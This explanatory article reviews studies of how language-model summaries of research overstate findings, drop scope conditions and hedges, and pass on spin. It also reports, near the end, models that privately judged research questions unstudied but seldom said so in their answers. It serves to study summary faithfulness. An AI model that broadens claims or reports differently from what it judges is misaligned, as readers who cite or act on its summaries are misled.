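# Overgeneralization and dropped caveats in language-model summaries of research

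## What a faithful summary has to preserve

Scientists, students and journalists use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to condense a research paper into a paragraph within seconds. Many of these summaries state a conclusion more broadly or more firmly than the paper does. Stating it more broadly is called overgeneralization, whether or not the broader conclusion is true. Models also leave out caveats, and sometimes attribute to an author a view that the author only quoted. Each of these errors makes the summary less faithful, meaning that it agrees less closely with its source.

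In March 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee gave Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B the abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, an injected medicine for type 2 diabetes (*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, 2025). The model wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes, which was a broader claim than the trial's own conclusion.

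| | Authors' conclusion | Model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes | The same |
| Outcome | Blood sugar control | The same |
| Comparison | Better than placebo | "Effective", compared with nothing |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Period | Through 26 weeks | Missing |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| Body-mass index (BMI) | No effect | Missing |
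| Safety | No verdict | "Safe" |
| Tense | Past | Present |

The abstract gives some basis for the word "safe". It reports more gastrointestinal side effects than with placebo, and a safety profile in line with that of adults. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* (Berman, Vidmar and Chao, 2023) reports that 73–75% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, against 69% on placebo, while serious events were rarer on the drug (2% against 6%). These results are fairly reassuring, but the word "safe" leaves out the details, and the abstract's conclusion doesn't mention safety.

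### Strength, reach, conditions and attribution

The strength of a claim is how firmly its author commits to it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared university press releases with the papers behind them and coded the strength of causal claims on a seven-point scale. A statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks low on this scale, "might increase" ranks higher, "can increase" higher still, and "increases" at the top.

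A faithful summary has to preserve the source's hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "in our view". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a lost hedge in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. A radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone, but when Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report, it gave the disease as the explanation. Belem and colleagues call a shift toward either more or less certainty "certainty distortion".

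Reach is the range of cases a claim covers. Summaries often extend it by using a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Generics leave unclear how many cases they cover. "Children like sweets", in Peters and Chin-Yee's example, could mean some children, most of them or all. A change of tense can be enough to extend the reach. In another of their examples, a trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 reported that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turned a finding about the people in that trial into a general claim about coffee.

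A scope condition is a stated limit on where a claim holds, such as a population, dose, period, model or assumption. "Through 26 weeks" is one. Deleting a condition usually extends a claim's reach, but it helps to treat the two separately. Reach can grow while every condition stays in place, as in the coffee example. Conditions are also easier to check than tense and generics, because a reader can list them beforehand and look for each one in the summary.

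Attribution shows the reader whose claim a sentence reports. Suppose a paper contains the line "Critics object that the test measures memorization", and its authors spend the next page answering the critics. A summary that keeps only "The test measures memorization" turns an objection into a finding. The model could not have made this mistake with the dulaglutide abstract, because everything in it comes from the trial's authors. There are many chances to make it in a paper full of opponents, quotations and hypothetical positions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for grading summaries of conversations. One item requires the summary to attribute every statement, opinion and decision to the participant who made it, and another covers negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions.

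These properties can change independently, and even in opposite directions within one sentence. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper which found that fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and dieting were correlated with unhealthy weight control. The version for the public changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a causal link with eating disorders, but it hedged that link with "could". Someone who compared only the certainty of the two versions would rate the public one as more cautious. Peters and Chin-Yee saw something similar in model summaries, where broadened claims often kept their "suggests" or "may".

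### Faithful and warranted

A claim has warrant when the evidence supports it, but it can still be an unfaithful summary of its source, as the dulaglutide sentence shows. Archdeacon (2022), in *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action*, recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration approve the drug, alongside diet and exercise, for patients aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes, and the agency did so that year. A doctor therefore has good support for calling dulaglutide an effective option for this group. The sentence still misreports the trial's abstract, and anyone who cites the trial for it attributes a general conclusion to a 26-week study of 154 patients when the paper did not draw one.

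The claim that the drug is "safe" is less well supported. Under the FDA label as revised in March 2026, people with a personal or family history of one type of thyroid cancer must not take the drug, and recent changes to the warnings include one about severe gastrointestinal reactions.

A summary can also faithfully repeat a paper's overstatement. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, a 2012 cohort study, found that press releases and news stories about trials tend to stress the benefits of the experimental treatment, and linked this to "spin" in the conclusions of the papers' abstracts. As Sumner and colleagues describe the study, a news story contained spin where the abstract had none in only four cases, so the journalists had mostly passed on what the scientists wrote.

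Anyone who measures faithfulness has to decide how to treat sources that are wrong. The usual choice is to compare the summary with the source without judging whether the source is correct. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a grading rubric for summaries of documents whose central claim may be deliberately false. A summary passes if it keeps the claim's original meaning and strength, and fails if it silently corrects the claim. A silent correction hides the mistake from readers who want to know what the document contains. A model can still flag the error separately. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise used the original text as their standard and did not judge whether its conclusions were warranted.

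With this choice, the resulting numbers measure only how far summaries depart from their sources, so a rate of overgeneralization is not a rate of false statements. It can also understate the total amount of exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues thought their figures were probably underestimates, since other scientists would consider some of the papers exaggerated to begin with.

### What a summary may leave out

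Every summary has to omit something. The dulaglutide abstract also includes fasting glucose levels, the design of a 26-week extension and the share of patients who reached a blood sugar target. A one-sentence summary can leave all of these out, because the reader will know less but won't believe anything the researchers would reject.

Keeping a claim but dropping part of it is different. Without the placebo comparison and the 26 weeks, the summary makes a new, broader claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* allows a summary to omit peripheral details, such as the number of researchers, the names of institutions and the methodology. Omitting the methodology is risky when summarizing research papers, because it includes the comparison group and the length of a trial, which determine what the result means.

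Some omissions mislead even though every remaining sentence is accurate. The BMI finding is a separate result and doesn't limit the blood sugar finding. But dulaglutide belongs to a class of drugs that Berman and colleagues describe as promoting weight loss, so if a summary omits the BMI finding, a reader who knows the class will probably assume that these patients lost weight too. A common definition of faithfulness cannot catch this because it covers only the claims a summary contains. Under the evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), for instance, a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. A better test for omissions is whether someone who read only the summary would draw a conclusion that the missing words would have prevented.

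A summary can keep important caveats without becoming much longer. This version leaves out the exact doses and the other medicines, and is five words longer than the model's sentence: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on BMI."

### How often people exaggerate

Human writers did all of this before language models existed. Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. Of the releases to which each measure applied, 40% gave readers more direct advice than the paper had, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% went further in applying studies of animals, cells or simulations to humans. The team's later study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths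 and colleagues, 2016), examined 534 press releases from journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*. It found inflated advice in 23% of the releases and 27% of the resulting news stories, and inflated causal claims in 21% of the releases and 38% of the stories. Across both sets of releases, only 14% of those reporting a correlational result included a caveat about cause.

Wührl and colleagues compared 800 pairs of findings, each with a sentence from a paper and its counterpart in science news or a tweet. The public version expressed more certainty in about 33% of the pairs, and it was more general in 42.5% of the news pairs and 67.4% of the tweet pairs. These percentages are rough because the raters often disagreed (agreement beyond chance was only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

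Belem and colleagues say that human writers inflate around 30% of findings, and cite three earlier studies for this figure. It roughly matches the results of Sumner and colleagues (2016) and Wührl and colleagues, although those teams counted different things. It fits the third study, *Lost in Translation?* (2009), less well. Brechman, Lee and Cappella compared 23 press releases on the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories. Their abstract gives no such rate, and they found no clear trend towards more deterministic claims in the news. They did find that the press releases already had missing qualifiers and oversimplified language.

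That agrees with Sumner and colleagues, who traced most exaggeration in the news to the press release. But in a later study by Brechman's team, the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010), 40 graduate students in genetics rated claims from press releases at 4.78 out of 7 for accuracy and claims from news stories at 4.0, so some accuracy was still lost between the press release and the news story. Practice may also have improved since 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported a fall in one type of exaggeration in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

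In *Generalization bias in science* (2022), Peters, Krauss and Braganza argued that scientists, too, automatically extend findings from their samples to larger populations, often without noticing and without enough evidence. Their theory draws on work across the cognitive sciences and doesn't provide a rate to compare with the others. If the theory is right, the texts that models learn from and the papers they summarize already tend towards general claims.

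### Temperature and odds ratios

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the instruction and the source text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The source influences every choice, but no step in this basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the source. The model can therefore use a stock phrase because it is common in that type of writing.

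Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives each candidate token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word would be "is" with probability 60% and "was" with probability 40%. At 0.5, the split becomes about 69 to 31. At 0, the model always takes the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness, but if "is" is the wrong word, the model now writes it every time. Programmers can usually set the temperature, but people using a chatbot's website often cannot. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT's default is widely assumed to be 0.7, though OpenAI had not disclosed it.

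Studies of summaries often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee found a generalized conclusion in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 50 of the 100 summaries GPT-4 Turbo wrote of them when given a plain prompt. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 50/50, or 1, for the summaries, so the odds ratio is 4, even though the summaries contained generalized conclusions only 2.5 times as often.

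The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of percentages widens as an event becomes common in one of the groups. When a university press release exaggerated what an animal or laboratory study meant for humans, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. The first share is roughly nine times the second, but Sumner and colleagues' odds ratio is 56. Researchers still often describe an odds ratio as "times as likely." Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract, for example, reports an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely."

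## Studies that compare summaries of research papers with their sources

The main evidence that models broaden research findings comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four of the journals were medical (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four were multidisciplinary, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summaries covered 100 full-length medical articles, all clinical studies.

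The two researchers picked four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. They reached some through the chatbot's website, as most people would, and others through a programming interface that let them set the temperature. Unless another prompt is named, the counts below come from their plain prompt, which simply asked for a summary. (Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them overgeneralize more, and temperature 0 made them do it less.)

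### Three ways to broaden a claim

Two experts checked the results reported in each text for generic claims, the present tense and recommendations. One abstract stated that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs", and ChatGPT-4 turned this into a generic claim about people at large, writing that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the present tense when it wrote that the shedding of a herpes virus "is common", where the abstract had "was frequent". Another abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients, and the same Claude model made this a recommendation, writing that the diet "should be considered".

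Texts with any of these features counted as generalized, and the rest as restricted. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.79 and 0.95, compared with about 0.2 among Wührl and colleagues' raters.

Peters and Chin-Yee then counted overgeneralizations in two ways. The "overall" count is the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the number of abstracts with one. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, this was 65 minus 20, or 45. The "specific" count is the number of restricted abstracts that received a generalized summary, which was 48 for ChatGPT-4o. The overall count is three lower because three generalized abstracts received restricted summaries.

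The specific count is more informative than the overall one, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, but the published table lists its overall overgeneralization as zero.

| Source of the text | Generalized, out of 100 | Abstracts broadened | Abstracts narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older group) | 34 | Not reported | Not reported |
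| GPT-4 Turbo (older group) | 50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| LLaMA 2 70B (older group) | 51 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude 2 (older group) | 19 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 (March 2025) | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (March 2025) | 89 | 71 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2025) | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 40 | 22 | 2 |
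| DeepSeek (March 2025) | 46 | 29 | 3 |

Newer models usually did worse than older ones from the same company. Meta's count rose from 51 to 89, and Anthropic's rose from 19 to 31 to 40. OpenAI's rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts and that no Claude model's did, but this understates how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet overgeneralized. It doubled the number of generalized conclusions, from 20 to 40, about the same as ChatGPT-4.5, which reached 41. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.064), and ChatGPT-4.5's just met it (p = 0.047). Both miss the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that the preprint's methods section sets for this analysis. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did stay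 closer to their sources than most of the other models.

### Against expert summaries

*NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by medical experts for other experts, had already summarized all 100 full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

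These odds ratios compare odds, not frequencies. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio of 39 against the abstracts as a tendency 39 times as strong, but that doesn't mean 39 times as often. A rate that starts at 20 in 100 can rise at most fivefold, to 100 in 100.

The figure of 4.85 also averages results that differ widely between models. The published coefficients convert to odds ratios, relative to the experts, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from some form of GPT-4 Turbo and none came from a Claude model, so the sample is too narrow to treat 4.85 as the general gap between chatbots and people.

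According to Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, chatbots are "nearly five times as likely" to generalize as their human counterparts and produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure is for LLaMA 3.3 under the prompt that warned against inaccuracies. Under the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8 out of 100 abstracts. The coders counted broader wording, which may or may not be inaccurate.

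### What the coding catches and what it misses

Judging by the tables, the coding rules seem to measure mostly tense. High agreement between coders shows only that they applied the rules in the same way. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the results down by type of shift for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of shifts from past to present tense: 23 of each for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain prompt, 41 for GPT-4 Turbo, and 10 for Claude 2. The counts match because a generic is in the present tense by definition and a recommendation nearly always is. In practice, a text therefore counts as generalized when it reports any result in the present tense.

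The findings therefore depend heavily on whether a change of tense counts as an error. One reason to count it is that the researchers may have avoided the broader claim on purpose, but the change is sometimes nearly harmless. In one of the randomly selected coded examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print, DeepSeek wrote that a study had concluded that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". The summary still mentioned the adults with obesity and the comparison with patients who had no surgery, and it kept the word "associated", so most readers would correctly understand what the study found.

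Other summaries in the same selection are much worse than the one about bariatric surgery, but they are coded the same way. One abstract describes a study that compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots, in patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. The study counted clots within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after such operations, but left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents a correlation as a cause.

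The rules can also miss real losses. A summary that dropped the dose, the comparison group and the length of a trial would still count as restricted if it stayed in the past tense and referred to the study's patients. And if an abstract already contains one generalized claim, no claim a model adds can count as a specific overgeneralization. GPT-4 Turbo introduced new generics in 51 of its 200 summaries but had only 41 specific overgeneralizations, so at least ten of those 51 summarized abstracts that already counted as generalized.

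Peters and Chin-Yee count broad claims even when they are hedged, such as LLaMA 3.3's sentence about enoxaparin, which begins with "the study suggests". They argue that hedged claims like this one are still a problem because the original researchers may have lacked the evidence for them. That is a fair reason to count them, but it means the rates measure only how broad the claims are, not how confidently they are stated.

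The choice of source texts had a large effect. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals. For the older models, the same subtraction gives 88 multidisciplinary summaries with generalized conclusions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for LLaMA 2 and 86 for Claude 2, so the total hardly changed. Nearly all the overgeneralization by older models came from the medical half, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models only on medical texts.

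House style is a likely reason. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals tend to use the past tense for results. A model that writes in the present tense, as is ordinary in *Nature*, will look biased when it summarizes the *Lancet* but not when it summarizes *Nature*. The change in the medical summaries is still real, because these journals use the past tense to keep a result tied to its trial. But the medical rates shouldn't be applied to fields where authors generalize freely in their abstracts.

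Summary length may also matter, because a single present-tense result was enough for a summary to count as generalized, and longer summaries had more chances to contain one. The regressions adjust for prompt, temperature and repeated tests, but not for length.

### Is a broader summary a mistake?

The most developed criticism of the study is Grawitch's essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, which accepts the counts but disputes what they mean. Grawitch argues that abstracts are deliberately the most restrained way in which scientists report their findings. Discussion sections go well beyond abstracts, and readers expect a summary to fall somewhere between the two and include some interpretation. When a summary is compared with an abstract, or with a digest written for clinicians, any interpretation counts as an error. Grawitch concludes that the study measures fidelity to a text and can't separate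 exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

Peters and Chin-Yee had partly anticipated this. They accept that generalizations are necessary in science and often useful to the public, who want to know what a result means for them now. But they take the source as the standard because someone who asks only for a summary of a text has not asked for its claims to be extended. They therefore count any change in the scope of those claims as a fault.

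Their standard is better for a reader who will cite or act on the paper, because a typical summary doesn't mark where the paper's claims end and the model's inferences begin. A human expert who writes "this probably holds for adults too" makes clear that the inference is their own. Grawitch has the stronger case on severity, because a rate that counts a changed verb the same as an invented causal claim doesn't measure how badly the summaries mislead.

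Peters and Chin-Yee point out that their human-written summaries, which came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, may not represent human summaries in general, and that press officers have stronger incentives to hype. Sumner and colleagues' figures for press releases support the second point, although their study coded different things. The gap between models and humans might have been much smaller if the models had been compared with university press offices.

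Experts writing for experts can broaden claims too. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) reproduces a one-sentence note from a review of farm-animal genetics. The note describes a paper that traced a gene affecting milk production in dairy cattle, but says the paper shows how the method can be applied "in farm animals". Readers of the review wouldn't feel misled, since the note is there to point them to a technique. The note would still probably count as a generalized conclusion under the 2025 coding.

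### Short summaries and titles

That note is one of 35,626 that Lyu and Ke collected from review articles whose authors add a sentence or so about the most important references. Lyu and Ke gave the abstracts of those references to five open-weight models (Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3), along with five worked examples and the length of the human note. The human notes averaged 25 words, compared with 29 for Gemma 3's and 153 for Qwen3's.

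The models kept closer to the abstracts' wording than the human notes did. About 46% of the words in a human note were absent from the abstract, compared with 33–40% for the models. Lyu and Ke say that part of the difference may come from the researchers having read the whole paper. The models' summaries were also harder to read than both the human notes and the abstracts.

Lyu and Ke did not measure overgeneralization, and how much a summary copies is a poor guide to it, so their findings are weak evidence against Peters and Chin-Yee. A summary can take nearly all its words from the source and still claim more than the source did. For example, replacing "was" with "is" adds at most one new word, and deleting "through 26 weeks" adds none.

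Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) provide better evidence that models can keep conditions in *How ChatGPT writes scientific titles in medical research*. They gave ChatGPT-4.0 the abstracts of 50 medical papers published in 2000 and asked it to write a title for each. Its titles named the study design, the population and the period more often than the original titles did. For example, it replaced "Variation and trends in incidence of childhood diabetes in Europe" with a title that specified type 1 diabetes, the register that supplied the data and the years 1989–94. It occasionally dropped a detail, as when it changed "twin case-control study" to "twin study".

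The model's titles were longer than the authors', with a median of 16 words against 12.5, and authors' titles are an easy standard to meet. But the same family of models had dropped details from 2023 abstracts, and here it added them. Medical titles often have a set place for the study design and population, usually after a colon, and all of ChatGPT's titles had a colon. Having a set place for these details may make them harder to leave out.

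None of these studies counts how many summaries omit a population, a dose, a duration or a stated limitation. This is the largest gap in this evidence, because readers would most want to know about these omissions, and the coding by tense is no substitute for counting them. Tang and colleagues (2023) found earlier that models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overgeneralized by leaving out an attribute such as the subtype of a disease.

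### When the abstract is already too strong

Abstracts are often flawed themselves, though the comparisons above treat them as sound. *Less is More* (2026) lists the problems that earlier medical research found when it compared abstracts with the full papers: missing information, numbers that don't match, incomplete reporting of harms, and conclusions stronger than the evidence. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites work by Ioannidis in which 17% of articles in top journals mentioned limitations in the main text and about 1% did so in places such as the abstract. A model given only the abstract therefore usually has no stated limitations to include in its summary.

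Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts also sound more certain than other parts of an article. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read the full text of thousands of articles from eight MDPI journals. It rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article's authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections scored about the same.

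This seems to conflict with Grawitch's description of the abstract as the most cautious part of a paper. Both can be true if authors hedge their main result in the discussion but speculate there about other things, since the ratings covered only the main result. Still, the caution relevant to someone summarizing that result seems to be in the discussion.

Thelwall did not test a tool that reads only abstracts. The claim that such tools will pass on too much confidence is inferred from ratings that one model produced and no human checked. Thelwall argues that a human check was unnecessary because what matters is how strong the claims seem to a model. This argument works for GPT-OSS 120B but is weaker for other models, which may read the same sentences differently.

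Some medical abstracts contain spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 models responded to spin, using 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had not shown a significant benefit on their main measure. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. In one of the trials, a breast cancer drug did not delay the disease significantly more than another drug did. The original abstract called it "at least as effective" as the other drug, and the rewritten one called it "not more effective".

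Each model read both versions and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for human experts in the earlier study. Many of the models could detect spin when asked to look for it. Average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that were good at detecting spin were influenced by it more than the experts were. When the models checked for spin before giving their ratings, the average increase fell to 1.14 points.

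Yun and colleagues then had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language and used three of the models as judges. The judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the plain version came from an abstract with spin, so the favorable impression had survived the rewriting. The team says it is unclear whether the models added to that impression. No human readers took part, so some of the gap could reflect the judges themselves being swayed by spin. On 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine, where GPT-4o had removed the spin, the gap was smaller, at 0.8 to 1.7 points.

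A summary that repeats "at least as effective" is faithful to its source, and coding by tense would not flag it, but it could still give a patient a false idea of the drug. Even when a summary of a medical abstract is faithful, the abstract's conclusion therefore needs to be checked against its own numbers.

### Evidence from 2026 models

All ten models in the 2025 study have since been replaced by their makers, and no one appears to have repeated the study on the newer models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on a single text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a test on one paper can't show how often models overgeneralize. Outside experts had also asked for broader tests. Patricia Thaine, the head of the company Private AI, suggested testing non-English texts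 and examining which types of claim are most prone to overgeneralization, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

The closest thing to a test of current models is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examined long reports that draw on many sources. It checked whether the reports' conclusions were stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. For each conclusion, one model searched the documents for support and another searched them for qualifications and counterevidence. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no distortion) to 5, with 3 marking a material distortion.

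On a set of 65 research questions, 27% of the conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring fault, which the team calls scope expansion, is presenting a result from one experimental setup as a general conclusion, the same error that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for. In one case, the evidence was that some image-recognition models of a certain type had needed less computing power in particular comparisons, but the report described the whole type as more efficient and less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new cases).

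These shares are probably too high, because one of the human annotators scored a sample of the claims and agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The ranking of companies also differs from 2025, when Claude models stayed closest to their sources. The tasks are too different to show that Anthropic and OpenAI have swapped places, but the older ranking is a weak basis for choosing a model now.

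Singha Roy and colleagues also tested directly what happens when a model reads more of its sources, which Thelwall's study did not. Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than a typical abstract. When the team supplied the full documents, the share of materially distorted conclusions fell modestly, from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. When the team also told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%.

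*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can reach the conclusions of 185 recent Cochrane reviews, each of which pools the evidence on a medical question. The best model tested in September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a factual score of 0.41 out of 1, up from 0.34 for the best model at the benchmark's release. The score combines wrong and missing facts, so it gives only a rough indication of overgeneralization.

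More capable models may not report research more faithfully, even when they understand it better. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had studied. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so clearly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also overstated what related papers had established, though they recognized most of these overstatements when Zyskind had them check the papers' full texts separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a wider gap between their judgments and what they reported. The models that could identify spin but were still misled by it had a similar problem.

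## Experiments on changes in expressed certainty, and their causes

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding does not measure the strength of a claim, so it cannot detect when a summary drops a word like "may". Belem and colleagues did measure it. They gave five models single sentences from research papers and chest X-ray reports, asked for a paraphrase, a news version or a simpler version, and checked whether the new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. They ran the experiments between March and May 2026, so most of their models are newer than those in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study.

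### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose that a number *c*, between 0 and 1, gives the certainty a text expresses. For an original text *o* and a model's rewrite *m*, the certainty difference is

δ = *c*(*m*) − *c*(*o*)

A positive δ is inflation, a negative δ is deflation, and zero means that the rewrite kept the certainty of the source. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, which equals the share with inflation plus the share with deflation. If a model rewrites ten sentences and three gain certainty while two lose it, the rate is 50% (30% inflation and 20% deflation), and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 1.5. A slight change in certainty counts as much as a large one.

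No instrument measures expressed certainty (*c*) directly. Belem and colleagues first tried existing scoring models, which rate one sentence at a time. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Because even the weaker sentence scored near the maximum, the model could hardly register an increase in certainty. The team therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side and estimate the direction of the change in certainty (δ), without first estimating *c* for each.

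The judge gets the pair as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which is the original. It writes out its reasoning and picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the task with the order reversed, because model judges can favor a text for its position. If both answers favor the same text, the weaker answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as unchanged. The two answers conflicted in 7–13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10–18% of the news versions. A stronger model that reviewed these disputed pairs rated half of them ties and could not settle another third, so counting them as unchanged seems reasonable.

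### How far to trust the judge

The team tested an earlier version of the judge's prompt on sentences that other models had edited to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. The judge detected 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Among 100 pairs meant to be equal, it reported nine increases in certainty and four decreases. Some of these may be real differences, since three of the researchers agreed poorly on such pairs. But a few of the changes the judge finds in ordinary rewrites are probably false positives, which matter most where the measured rate is low.

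Belem and colleagues then compared the final judge with human raters on 240 pairs from the scientific rewrites. The raters were in the United States and had at least an undergraduate degree. After exclusions, 129 remained, each of whom had judged 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, giving about 11 ratings per pair. The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.25. The judge matched the group better than a typical rater did. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the raters' average, while individual raters had a mean correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others.

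Because agreement between raters was low, a verdict on a single sentence is unreliable, and a rate of 48% doesn't mean that any particular reader would notice a change in 48% of the rewrites. Comparisons between tasks or models are fairly safe, since averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of the noise. The judge also had to meet only a low standard, which was to do better than one person at a task on which people disagree. The raters compared scientific findings, so the results for X-ray reports depend on a judge that nobody had checked against readers of such reports.

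### How often rewriting changes certainty

The scientific sentences were 397 findings from papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The medical sentences were 800 sentences from radiologists' findings, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed in either direction, and the ratio of increases to decreases.

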